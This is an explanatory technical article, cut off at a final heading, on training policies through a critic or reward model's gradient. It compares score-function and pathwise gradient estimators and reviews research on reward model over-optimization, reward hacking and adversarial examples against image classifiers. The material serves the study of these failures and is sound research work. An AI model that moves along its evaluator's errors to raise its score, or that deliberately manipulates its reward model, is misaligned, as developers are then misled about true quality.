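# Policies trained by gradients through a critic or differentiable reward model

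## Actors, evaluators and the question of how one trains the other

Many machine-learning systems contain one neural network that produces outputs and another that scores them. In a robot, the producing network sets the torque at each joint, and the scoring network estimates how much reward will follow. In an image generator, the producing network draws a picture, and the scoring network predicts how much people will like it. Training the producing network means changing its weights so that its outputs score higher. Some methods sample outputs, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more probable. Others differentiate the scoring network to find which small change to the output would raise the score fastest, then adjust the producing network so that its output changes in that way.

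The *actor*, or policy, is the network that produces outputs, and the *evaluator* is the network that scores them. The true objective is what the designers wanted the evaluator to measure, such as the distance the robot actually covers or people's actual opinion of the picture. Neither network has direct access to it. Because the evaluator learned from a finite set of examples, its scores will be wrong for some outputs, and an actor trained for long enough to raise its score may end up producing them. One might suspect that this happens sooner when the training method computes the direction in which the score rises fastest.

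### States, rewards and returns

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard vocabulary. At each step the actor receives a state s and picks an action a, and the environment returns a reward r (a single number) and a new state. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state; a deterministic policy maps each state to exactly one action. The *return* adds up the rewards of a run:

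G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the actor gets a slightly higher return by reaching the reward sooner. The goal of training is to raise the expected return J, the average of G over starting states, the actor's random choices and the randomness of the environment.

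Tuning a chatbot is a one-step case of the same scheme. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends after a single reward.

### Critics

A *critic*, written Q(s,a), is a learned estimate of the return if the actor takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A straightforward way to fit a critic is to average the returns from many completed runs. These averages are noisy because each return is a sum of many chance events, and each run must end before anything can be learned from it.

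*Temporal-difference learning* avoids the wait. After a single step, the critic has a real reward r in hand and can make a fresh prediction from the new state s′ and the next action a′. The update moves the old prediction towards the reward plus the new prediction:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

where η is a step size. Murphy works through a corridor of three cells in which the only reward, worth 1, comes from stepping out at the far end. With γ = 0.9, a step size of 1 and a′ taken as the best next action, the first run gives the forward move in the last cell a value of 1. The second run gives the forward move in the middle cell a value of 0.9, and the third gives the first cell 0.81. Value seeps backwards, and no cell except the last ever learns from the reward directly.

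A critic therefore trains largely on its own predictions for later states, which is called bootstrapping. An error in a later estimate becomes part of the target for an earlier one. As Murphy explains, the update does not descend any fixed objective, and when the critic is a neural network and the data come from another policy, the estimates can grow without limit. A common remedy is to compute the targets with a frozen older copy of the critic. A critic's errors come from both too little data and its own past errors, but running the robot again tests them against real rewards.

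### Reward models and the KL penalty

No environment hands out a reward for a good summary or a pleasing picture. Developers collect comparisons instead: a person looks at two responses to the same prompt x and says which is better. A *reward model* r(x,y) is a network that assigns each finished response y a score, and the usual way to fit it, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices by

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,A) − r(x,B)]))

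The formula predicts an even split when two scores are equal, and about 73% of comparisons going to the higher score when the gap is one point. It uses only the difference between scores, so the scores have no natural zero or ceiling.

The actor then trains against the reward model, usually with a tether. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, give the standard objective, which is to maximize

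E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the policy before tuning and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the new policy's outputs of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one concentrates on responses the old one would rarely have given. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, and the second term is called the *KL penalty*. For a sense of scale, drawing 1,000 responses from the original model and keeping the highest-scoring one gives a divergence of about 6 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), and drawing 60,000 gives about 10.

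### How the score reaches the actor

Suppose an actor proposes a torque for each of a robot arm's seven joints, and the evaluator gives the proposal a score of 3.2. One way to train the actor is to raise the probability of those torques if 3.2 is above the typical score and lower it otherwise. This method, called the *score-function gradient*, uses only the evaluator's score, so a person could supply the score instead.

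The other option is to differentiate the evaluator. Backpropagation then yields the *action gradient*, a list of seven numbers, one per torque, each giving the rate at which the score changes with that torque. The chain rule converts this into a gradient with respect to the actor's weights, called the *pathwise gradient*. If the actor's output is a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, the action gradient has 786,432 entries. Tuning a generator this way against a reward model is called *reward backpropagation*.

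Murphy calls the slope more informative than a scalar reward. That must be true of information about the evaluator, but the slope carries no more information about the true objective than the evaluator itself has. Using the slope also requires a continuous output, such as a torque that can rise by a hundredth, rather than a discrete one, such as a word.

Actor-critic methods differ in whether they pass gradients from the critic to the actor. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) differentiates its critic at every actor update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long a standard method for language models, uses its critic to predict the expected score and subtracts this baseline from the score the sample received, so no derivative passes from the critic into the action. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic and uses as its baseline the average score of a group of answers,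 often about eight, to the same prompt.

### Over-optimization and adversarial directions

*Over-optimization*, often called reward hacking, is the stage of training at which the evaluator's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how optimizing a fixed learned reward model almost always raises that model's score but may not improve the result as judged by human preferences.

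Reward model overoptimization is hard to measure because the true reward is unavailable. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized language models against the proxies, either with PPO or by drawing many responses and keeping the one the proxy scored highest, and tracked both scores. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The decline was smaller with larger proxies and more data.

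Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mostly to the actor leaving the region where the proxy had training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Wang and colleagues give much the same account of large models in general, in which strong optimization moves the actor towards outputs that the evaluator's training data hardly covered. Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise (with the gold score normally distributed and the noise either normal or tightly bounded), selecting on the proxy still raises the gold score, though less efficiently.

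In these experiments, the KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have done, but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates how far a policy can safely be optimized to the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Where data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the attainable gain by only about 1.4, ignoring constants. The law closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies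 of up to 4 billion parameters.

An *adversarial direction* is a change in the output that raises the evaluator's score without raising what the evaluator was meant to measure. Padding an answer can be one, and so can adding a faint pattern across thousands of pixels, as in adversarial examples for image classifiers. The idea is narrower than over-optimization, which is a stage in a training run. An adversarial direction is a property of the evaluator at a particular output, and it exists whether or not any actor moves along it. The term does not imply intent here, although Gao and colleagues reserve "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, which they thought their models were too weak to do.

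### Faster, or different?

The measurements above don't show whether following the evaluator's gradient finds its errors faster than reinforcing samples does, or whether it finds different errors. Gao and colleagues tested PPO and best-of-many selection, and Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-many selection and a reweighting of the original policy by score. All of these methods use the evaluator's score but not its gradient. The theoretical model behind the 2026 law treats possible responses as unrelated items with independent rewards, so nothing in it corresponds to a gradient.

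Divergence from the starting policy is a poor measure of how fast a method overoptimizes its evaluator. Gao and colleagues found that PPO diverged much further than best-of-n selection, both before and after the gold score peaked, although the two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score. They add that a very small, well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour a great deal with little divergence, and one would expect a gradient through the evaluator to find such changes. A fairer comparison measures how much true quality each method has gained or lost when it reaches the same evaluator score.

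Each method may find evaluator errors that the other misses. Reinforcement can only strengthen what the actor has already produced, so an error that requires thousands of coordinated small changes may never appear in a sample, while the evaluator's gradient can lead directly to it. But the gradient only describes the area immediately around the current output. If an error lies beyond a stretch of low scores, the gradient points away from it, while a sample can reach it by chance. Which effect matters more probably depends on the evaluator and on how widely the actor explores.

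Whether a policy trained through an evaluator comes to pursue the score itself is a separate question, and the answer is disputed. Evidence that the gradient leads a policy into the evaluator's errors is not, by itself, evidence of what the policy has learned to aim at. If a reward model overrates bright colours, a generator trained through it may produce garish pictures without containing any representation of a score. An actor that did aim at the score might still behave well for as long as the evaluator was accurate.

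Whether the evaluator keeps learning while the actor trains is a separate question from the choice of gradient, and it may matter as much. An evaluator can correct an error that the actor has begun to exploit only if it receives fresh data about the actor's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues calculate from their fitted curves that splitting the same total drift into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final gold score in proportion to log k, though they did not test this. The systems in the table differ in both respects. One of them, the generative adversarial network, pairs an image generator with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. Another, *training in imagination*, trains an actor on trajectories that a learned model of the environment generates.

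| System | Actor | Evaluator | Evaluator retrained during training? | Gradient used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG and its successors TD3 and SAC (robots, simulated bodies) | Controller with continuous actions | One or two critics | Yes, on new experience | Pathwise |
| Image generator, reward backpropagation | Image generator | Reward model | Usually not | Pathwise |
| Image generator, reinforced samples | Image generator | Reward model | Usually not | Score-function |
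| Generative adversarial network | Image generator | Discriminator | Yes, in alternation with the actor | Pathwise |
| World-model agent | Policy trained in imagination | Critic and reward predictor | Yes | Pathwise in some versions, score-function in others |
| Language model with PPO | Language model | Reward model, plus a critic as baseline | Critic yes, reward model usually not | Score-function |
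| Language model with GRPO | Language model | Reward model or an automatic check of the answer | Usually not | Score-function |

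## Two ways to estimate the gradient of expected reward

Training should move the actor's weights along the gradient of its expected score. That gradient averages over every output the actor might produce, so no one can compute it exactly for a real system, and training methods estimate it from samples. The score-function gradient and the pathwise gradient are two such estimates. They are easiest to compare on a problem with one step, no state, and a single number as the action.

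Let θ stand for the actor's weights, π(a) for the probability density the actor gives to action a, and r(a) for the evaluator's score. The quantity to raise is

J(θ) = E[r(a)] = ∫ π(a) r(a) da

Changing the weights θ changes which actions the actor tends to pick but not the score of any given action, which makes the gradient awkward to estimate. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) reviews more than fifty years of work on gradients of this form, which also come up in option pricing and the study of queues. It groups the methods into those that differentiate the probabilities and those that differentiate the score.

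### Differentiating the probabilities

Start by moving the gradient inside the integral, where it acts only on π:

∇J = ∫ r(a) ∇π(a) da

This is no longer an average over the actor's own actions, so drawing actions does not estimate it. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a), and substituting that brings the average back:

∇J = ∫ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) da = E[r(a) ∇log π(a)]

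This is the score-function gradient. (Statisticians call ∇log π the "score", which is unrelated to the evaluator's score.) We estimate it by drawing some actions, multiplying the evaluator's score for each by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results. For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². An action with a positive score therefore moves the mean toward itself, and over many draws the mean moves toward the side with better scores.

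The formula doesn't use the evaluator's slope, so the evaluator can be a pass-or-fail test and the actions can be discrete. But the actor's log-probability must be computable and differentiable. Mohamed and colleagues add that changing the weights must not change which actions are possible. For example, suppose the actor picks an action a uniformly between 0 and θ, and the score is a. The average score is θ/2, so the true gradient is +1/2, but the formula returns −1/2. It accounts for the lower density inside the range as θ rises, but misses the new actions that appear at the edge.

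Raw scores make for noisy estimates. If every action scores between 99 and 101, each sample tugs hard on the weights, and the useful signal is a small difference between large tugs. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b, as PPO and GRPO do:

∇J = E[(r(a) − b) ∇log π(a)]

Probabilities add up to one, so ∇log π averages to zero, and subtracting any constant b from the score leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Setting b near the typical score removes most of the noise. Mohamed and colleagues recommend always using at least a running average of past scores as b.

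### Differentiating the score

The pathwise derivation first separates the randomness from the weights. A Gaussian action can be written as a = μ + σz, where z is a standard normal draw that does not depend on θ. The expected score becomes

J(θ) = E[r(μ + σz)]

where the average now runs over z alone. The gradient passes straight inside, and the chain rule gives

∇J = E[r′(a) · da/dθ]

For the mean, da/dμ is 1, so each sample contributes the evaluator's slope at its action. For the standard deviation, da/dσ is z. When the actor is a neural network with many outputs, r′(a) becomes the action gradient, and ordinary backpropagation through the actor multiplies it by da/dθ.

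This estimate needs an evaluator with a usable slope. A pass-or-fail test has zero slope almost everywhere, so the actor would learn nothing from it. The output also has to be continuous, although some relaxations replace a discrete word with a soft mixture of words. The estimate doesn't require log-probabilities, so it can be used to train generative adversarial networks. An image generator that turns random noise into a picture is easy to differentiate, even though it may have no density that anyone can calculate.

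### Why both agree on average

Both derivations begin with the same J and only rewrite it. Wherever the policy and the evaluator allow both, the two expectations must therefore be equal. For a Gaussian policy this takes one line to check. The density's own derivative is π′(a) = −π(a)(a − μ)/σ², and integrating by parts moves the derivative from π onto r:

E[r(a)(a − μ)/σ²] = −∫ r(a) π′(a) da = ∫ r′(a) π(a) da = E[r′(a)]

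The boundary terms vanish as long as r grows more slowly than the Gaussian's tails decay. So the score-function method also measures the evaluator's slope, but by comparing the evaluator's scores on either side of the mean instead of differentiating it.

Given the same stochastic policy and the same smooth evaluator, neither estimate pushes the policy toward the evaluator's errors more than the other does on average. If the pathwise estimate, which takes the gradient through the evaluator, is still more likely to lead an actor into those errors, the reason must be how much the estimates vary, or training setups where the conditions for equality fail.

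### An evaluator with a ripple

Suppose the true reward is −a², so that the best action is 0, and the evaluator has learned this with a small error:

r(a) = −a² + 0.1 sin(50a)

The score is never wrong by more than 0.1, but the slope can be wrong by as much as 5, because r′(a) = −2a + 5 cos(50a). At a = 1 the true slope is −2, which points towards the optimum. The cosine of 50 radians is about 0.965, so the evaluator's slope is −2 + 4.8, or about +2.8.

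A deterministic actor that starts at a = 1 therefore moves the wrong way. With small steps it climbs to the top of the nearest ripple, at about 1.03, and stops. The evaluator's score has risen by 0.06 and the true reward has fallen by almost as much.

Now give the actor Gaussian noise. Averaging the cosine over the noise shrinks it by a factor of exp(−(50σ)²/2), so with the mean at μ both estimators expect

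E[r′(a)] = −2μ + 5 cos(50μ) · exp(−(50σ)²/2)

With σ = 0.1, the factor is about four in a million, and the expected gradient at μ = 1 is −2, as it should be. With σ = 0.01, the factor is 0.88, and the expected value of both estimators is about +2.3. The sign changes at σ ≈ 0.027, roughly a fifth of the distance between ripples.

| Setting, at μ = 1 | Expected gradient | Variance per sample, score-function with baseline | Variance per sample, pathwise |
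|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | +2.8 | Not defined | 0 |
| σ = 0.01 | +2.3 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| σ = 0.1 | −2.0 | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| σ = 0.1, evaluator without the ripple | −2.0 | 8.1 | 0.04 |

With either estimator, a stochastic actor follows the gradient of a smoothed evaluator, in which each score is an average over nearby actions. This smoothing removes errors much narrower than the actor's noise. A deterministic actor follows the gradient of the evaluator itself, including those errors.

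Blurring does not correct broad errors. If the evaluator overrated large actions by 3 points per unit, both estimators would have an expected value of +1 at a = 1 for any σ, and both would push the actor away from the best action. Noise also lowers the true reward, by 0.01 on average for an actor centred on the best action with σ = 0.1. The expected gradient with respect to σ at that noise level is about −0.2, so an actor that can adjust its own noise will reduce it, and the ripples will return.

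### How far single samples scatter

Two estimators can agree on average and still behave very differently in training, because each update uses only a few samples. Without the ripple, the pathwise estimate is just −2a. It varies only as much as the action does, which gives a variance of 0.04. The score-function estimate multiplies a noisy score by a noisy log-probability gradient, and even with the average score as baseline its variance is 8.1. Getting the standard error down to 0.1 would take 4 pathwise samples or about 810 score-function samples. (With the ripple and no baseline at all, the score-function variance would be about 115.)

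With the ripple, the pathwise estimate has the higher variance. The ripple adds only 0.5 to the score-function variance, because the scores barely change, but it adds 12.5 to the pathwise variance, because the slopes vary between about −7 and +3. A fine ripple of height A and frequency k adds roughly (A/σ)²/2 to the score-function variance and (Ak)²/2 to the pathwise variance, which is larger by a factor of (kσ)². The ripples that policy noise averages away therefore also make the pathwise estimate noisy. With σ = 0.01, the pathwise estimate has a variance of only 0.9, but it is centered on the wrong value, so about 96% of single samples point away from the optimum.

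Mohamed and colleagues find the same reversal when they estimate gradients for cos(kx) under a Gaussian. The pathwise variance grows with k and eventually exceeds the score-function variance. In general, the pathwise variance is bounded by the square of the function's steepest slope, which here grows with k. They also point out that in machine learning the function is often being learned too, so the better estimator may change during training.

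The steepest-slope bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, which matters more for large actors than the ripple does. If the action in the example had a second coordinate with its own copy of the reward and ripple, random variation from that coordinate would raise the variance of the score-function estimate for the first coordinate by about 4.5, to 13.1. The pathwise variance would stay at 12.5, so the score-function method would lose its advantage.

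The gap between the two estimates is very large for images. If an evaluator has a constant slope over D outputs and we average N score-function samples with a good baseline, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true slope is about √(N/(N + D)), where 1 means perfect alignment. For a 512-by-512 colour image, which has 786,432 numbers, 1,000 samples give a cosine of about 0.04. One pathwise sample gives the slope exactly. A real generator shares its weights across pixels, which can narrow the gap. This calculation gives a rough size for the earlier worry about faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels, which the pathwise gradient detects at once but sampling loses in noise. Sampling also loses real improvements that are spread just as thinly, so its high variance slows the actor's progress towards better pictures as well as its progress into the evaluator's errors.

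Mohamed and colleagues fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to 569 breast-cancer records. With five samples per update, the pathwise method trained stably at a learning rate ten times higher than the score-function method could use, and it converged sooner. Better variance reduction partly narrowed the difference. With a correction built from the function's local curvature, ten score-function samples did as well as a hundred without it. They recommend the pathwise estimator by default when everything is continuous, and the score-function estimator when the score is a black box and there are many parameters. They also cover a third option, the measure-valued gradient, which often has low variance and never differentiates the score, but it needs two evaluations for every parameter, which makes it impractical for large networks.

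### Where the equality fails

The proof assumes a stochastic policy, a complete gradient, unmodified updates and one shared evaluator. Practical systems often drop at least one of these.

A deterministic actor has no action density to differentiate, so only the pathwise form remains, and the deterministic policy gradient theorem justifies using it. *Model-free Policy Learning with Reward Gradients* (Lan, Tosatto and colleagues, 2022) describes DDPG as the special case in which the noise distribution has shrunk to a single point. A robot trained this way usually still adds random noise to its actions while it gathers data. The actor's update does not average the critic over that noise if it takes the critic's gradient with respect to the action at the noiseless action.

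The mismatch can also run the other way. In *ReDiF*, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) train a fast image generator with score-function gradients. Their method needs noise at every drawing step to define a probability, but they deploy the generator without that noise. They don't claim that the mismatch is harmless, and they measure all their results without the noise so that any harm shows up.

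**Truncated backpropagation.** Many image generators build a picture over a chain of steps, and the exact pathwise gradient is a sum with one term per step. Computing every term requires storing or recomputing the whole chain, and the terms can explode in size over long chains. A common shortcut is to backpropagate through only the last few steps, but as Tighkhorshid and colleagues note, the earliest steps then receive no credit. This biases the gradient estimate, which can point in an entirely different direction if the early and late terms disagree. The score-function estimator handles one step at a time, so there is less need to leave any out.

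**Clipped updates.** PPO reuses each batch of samples for several updates and tracks how much each sampled action's probability has changed since the batch was collected. If an action scored better than expected and its probability has already risen by more than a set margin, PPO sets its gradient to zero. It does the same for a worse-than-expected action whose probability has already fallen far enough. Clipping has no effect on the first update of each batch, because no probability has changed yet. After that, the average update is no longer the gradient of the expected score, because PPO excludes some samples based on the direction in which they would change the action's probability.

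A critic is trained to match values, and a close match in value guarantees little about its slope. The ripple has a mean squared error of 0.005 in value and 12.5 in slope. Actor-critic methods that sample actions can often avoid relying on that slope. When PPO scores actions by the rewards that actually followed and uses its critic only as a baseline, errors in the critic add variance but do not change the expected gradient direction. DDPG follows only its critic's slope. The equality does not apply here because the two methods no longer share an evaluator.

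That escape is no longer available when the critic's own predictions replace the later rewards, as they often do in practice. In *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021) show that, for the form of actor-critic they analyse, using a learned critic in place of the true values shifts the actor's objective from the true one by the critic's temporal-difference error, averaged over the states and actions the policy visits. An actor that ignores this term follows a biased gradient even if it never differentiates the critic with respect to an action. They add estimates of the missing term to an existing algorithm, soft actor-critic, and report that this can improve both learning speed and final performance.

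### Estimators that combine the two

A designer can combine both estimators in one problem. Some distributions have no convenient form in which the noise is fully independent of the weights. Mohamed and colleagues show that the gradient then splits into a pathwise part, for the weights' effect through the transformation, and a score-function part, for their effect on the remaining noise. Software can make the same division automatically by differentiating through the differentiable parts of a computation and using log-probabilities for the rest.

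Lan and colleagues apply the idea to control. In many tasks the designer wrote the reward function and knows its slope, while no one knows the slope of the environment's dynamics. Their reward policy gradient (RPG) uses the pathwise form for the immediate reward and the score-function form for v(s′), the value of the state that follows:

∇J = E[∇r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ∇log π(a|s)]

where the first gradient passes through the action. With an exact reward and exact values this is unbiased, and it needs no model of the environment. On a small control problem with a known exact answer, the estimation errors of the ordinary policy gradient needed a plot scale running to 100,000, and those of RPG a scale running to 12. Neither estimator had a baseline, however, so part of the gap is noise that a baseline would have removed cheaply.

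Lan and colleagues' one-step tasks, which compare RPG with PPO, come closest to a direct comparison of the two gradients. With no later states, RPG becomes a pure pathwise gradient through a learned reward network. On a reward shaped like a single peak, RPG found the best action faster than PPO when the peak was reasonably sharp. On a reward shaped like a hole, which is steep near the starting point and flat further out, RPG escaped faster but then slowed down and finished behind PPO. A pathwise update shrinks as the slope flattens, while a score-function update at least does not need a local slope at the sampled action.

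On six simulated robot tasks with 30 runs each, RPG clearly beat PPO on three (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) and was slightly ahead on Reacher. It was behind on Ant and clearly behind on Swimmer. On a physical robot arm that had to reach for targets, the two did equally well over five runs. These gains are modest compared with the drop in estimation error on the small control problem, where the estimators used the true reward and value functions. In the robot experiments, RPG had to learn its reward function. A simple navigation task in the same paper suggests that this slows learning, since RPG learned faster with the gradient of the true reward than with the gradient of a learned reward, though both versions ended up at a similar level and beat PPO.

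With a learned reward, RPG also needs accurate slopes but trains on values. The theorem that extends RPG to learned rewards requires a reward network whose slopes have the smallest possible squared error, but the algorithm fits the network's predicted rewards to the observed ones because a robot's experience doesn't include the slopes.

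## Gradient ascent on a fixed classifier: the adversarial example

An image classifier with frozen weights can act as an evaluator, with its score for a chosen class as the reward. There is no policy to train, so gradient ascent changes the image directly. A small step along the gradient of the score produces a slightly different image with a higher score. The outcome depends only on the starting image, the size of the steps and the classifier's gradients.

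### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used this kind of search to find out how little an image must change before a network mislabels it. For an image x and a wrong label chosen in advance, they looked for the change r that minimized

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, wrong label)

while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The constant c sets the price of a large change, and they adjusted it until they had a small change that switched the label. The search succeeded on every network and every image they tried. With AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, they turned correctly classified photographs into "ostriches" by an average change of 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That is less than two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file, and people could hardly see it.

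Random changes caused far fewer errors. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.058 per pixel made a small network misclassify every image, while Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. Even with noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, a network got about half right.

Later classifiers have the same weakness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, cites a leading defence that correctly classified 74% of unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a standard image dataset with 1,000 classes. Its accuracy fell to 43% under adversarial changes of up to 4/255.

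### Why faint changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occupy rare pockets spread densely through the space of images, like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause, which applies even to a linear score w·x. If each pixel value may change by at most ε, the best strategy is to raise every value with a positive weight by ε and lower every value with a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by

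ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

which grows in proportion to the number of pixel values n, although no single value has moved by more than ε.

Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has n = 150,528 values. Let every weight have size 0.01, with a mixture of signs, and let ε be 1/255, a single brightness level. The score rises by

0.01 × 150,528 / 255 ≈ 5.9

If the score is the log-odds of a class, that is enough to take its probability from 10% to about 98%. Now move each value up or down by the same amount at random. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in score is

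0.01 × √150,528 / 255 ≈ 0.015

The ratio between the two is √n, or 388, which is the largest possible for n values. Gaussian weights would give about 310, and a score that depended on only a few pixels would give much less.

The extra 5.9 is an error here because changing each pixel by one brightness level cannot turn a cat into a dog, so a classifier that changes its label from cat to dog must be wrong. The arithmetic alone would not make it an error.

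Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them to be nearly so because that makes them easy to train. Their *fast gradient sign method* treats the network as linear around the current image and takes one step:

change = ε · sign(slope of the loss with respect to the image)

A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of the images after such a step with ε = 0.25. A deeper network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the altered digits because the originals are almost pure black and white.

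### What sampling would have to do

As with the earlier estimate for images, a method that uses only scores needs many trials to find a direction that the slope gives at once. In the linear example, the best of 100,000 random changes would raise the score by about 0.07, roughly 1% of the gain from following the slope. Averaging over trials, as the score-function gradient does, works better than keeping the best one. After 1,000 trials, the average has the correct sign for about 53% of the weights, and a change built from those signs raises the score by 0.38. After 150,528 trials, one per input value, 84% of the signs are correct and the gain is 4.0.

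Goodfellow and colleagues also compare gradient steps with evolutionary search. Earlier researchers had evolved images over tens of thousands of generations until a network confidently mislabelled them. Goodfellow and colleagues instead took a single gradient step from random noise, and the network assigned the resulting image to the chosen class about 75% of the time, averaged over ten classes. They caution that the success rate may drop on datasets with more classes.

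Some classifier errors can be found without using a gradient. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed pure Gaussian noise to a digit classifier, it gave some digit a probability above one half in 98% of cases. A sampling method that moved far enough from real images would find such high scores even without guidance.

If the linear account is right, an actor's own noise would not remove adversarial directions, because scores change steadily along them rather than fluctuating over short distances. Goodfellow and colleagues traced a network's scores along an adversarial direction and found long stretches where the scores changed linearly and the wrong label persisted, rather than small pockets of error. Training on images with random noise of ±ε per pixel barely helped, leaving the error on adversarial examples at 86.2%. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

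Different networks share many of these directions. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data, made adversarial examples against one, and enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel. The other network misclassified 43% of these examples, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to networks learning similar weights for the same task. A second evaluator is therefore a weaker check on the first than it might seem.

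### From one image to a trained actor

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking in the tuning of image generators as an adversarial attack on the reward model, and the FAR.AI essay points out that the "adversary" may just be the training algorithm. But an attacker edits the pixels of one image, whereas training edits an actor's weights, which have to work for every input.

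Let the actor turn an input x (a prompt and some random noise, say) into an output y. Write a(x) for the action gradient at that output, and J(x) for the actor's *Jacobian*, the table of how fast each number in the output moves when each weight changes. In this notation the pathwise gradient is

E[J(x)ᵀ a(x)]

A small training step of size η then changes the output for a given input x by about

η · E′[J(x) J(x′)ᵀ a(x′)]

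where the average E′ runs over the training inputs x′. In an attack on a single image, the change would simply follow a(x). Here the Jacobians stand in between, and they remove any change to the output that no adjustment of the weights can produce. The average also cancels changes that would pull the same weights in opposite directions for different inputs.

The limit on what the weights can produce may not protect the evaluator much. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied an attacker confined to a random m-dimensional subspace of an image's d dimensions. If the boundary between classes does not curve too sharply, the smallest change that switches the label is about √(d/m) times as large as without the restriction. Confining the attacker to 1% of the dimensions makes the change only ten times as large, which may still be too faint to see. In the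 linear example, such an attacker could gain about 0.59 with a change of the same overall length, about 39 times the effect of a random change. However, the changes an actor can produce are not a random subspace. A generator trained on photographs can probably alter shapes and colours more easily than it can add precise static, which would make the restriction tighter than this estimate.

Averaging over inputs has a stronger effect. The clearest case is an actor that can only add one learned pattern to all its outputs, so its gradient is the average of the action gradients. Suppose each action gradient is the sum of a part common to all images, with length 0.1, and a part specific to one image, with length 1. An attack on a single image would mostly use the specific part. But if the specific parts point in unrelated directions, their average over 10,000 images has a length of about 0.01,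 while the common part still has a length of 0.1, so the actor learns little besides the common pattern.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built a single pattern that changes a network's label for most photographs it is added to. They went through 10,000 photographs in turn. Whenever the current pattern failed to change a photograph's label, they added the smallest extra change that did, then trimmed the total back to a size limit. With a limit of 10 brightness levels per pixel, a single pattern changed the label of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on which of six networks they attacked. On one of the networks, the universal pattern changed the label of 85% of images, compared with 10% for random patterns of the same overall length.

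They trace this to the geometry of the classifier. For many different images, the directions that lead most quickly out of the correct class lie largely in the same small subspace. Even shifting images along a random direction within a 100-dimensional version of this subspace fooled the network on 38% of new images. Adversarial directions therefore share a large component, which averaging over inputs preserves.

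Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted any change of label as a success for a universal perturbation, whereas an actor trained on a reward has to raise one particular score. Their perturbations did push most images towards a few dominant labels, even though the method did not target particular labels, so a perturbation that raises one particular score on most images seems likely to exist. Retraining the classifier helped only a little. After they trained one network on images altered with ten such perturbations, a newly computed one still fooled it on 76% of images, down from 94%, and further rounds of retraining brought no improvement. The discriminator in a generative adversarial network is corrected far more often than this classifier was.

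A large actor can also learn to make different changes for different inputs, instead of adding one pattern to all of them. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) describes a small generator that turns a random vector into varied adversarial perturbations in a single step, without seeing the image it will alter. This is only indirect evidence about reward training, because the generator was trained to increase a statistical distance between natural and altered images rather than to raise a chosen score.

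The actor usually has no limit on the size of its changes either. Attackers cap the change to an image so that its true label stays the same, but an actor's outputs can drift far over thousands of updates unless the designer adds a restraint such as a KL penalty. They may end up as unlike real photographs as the Gaussian noise that the digit classifier readily accepted.

### Classifiers whose slopes lead to pictures

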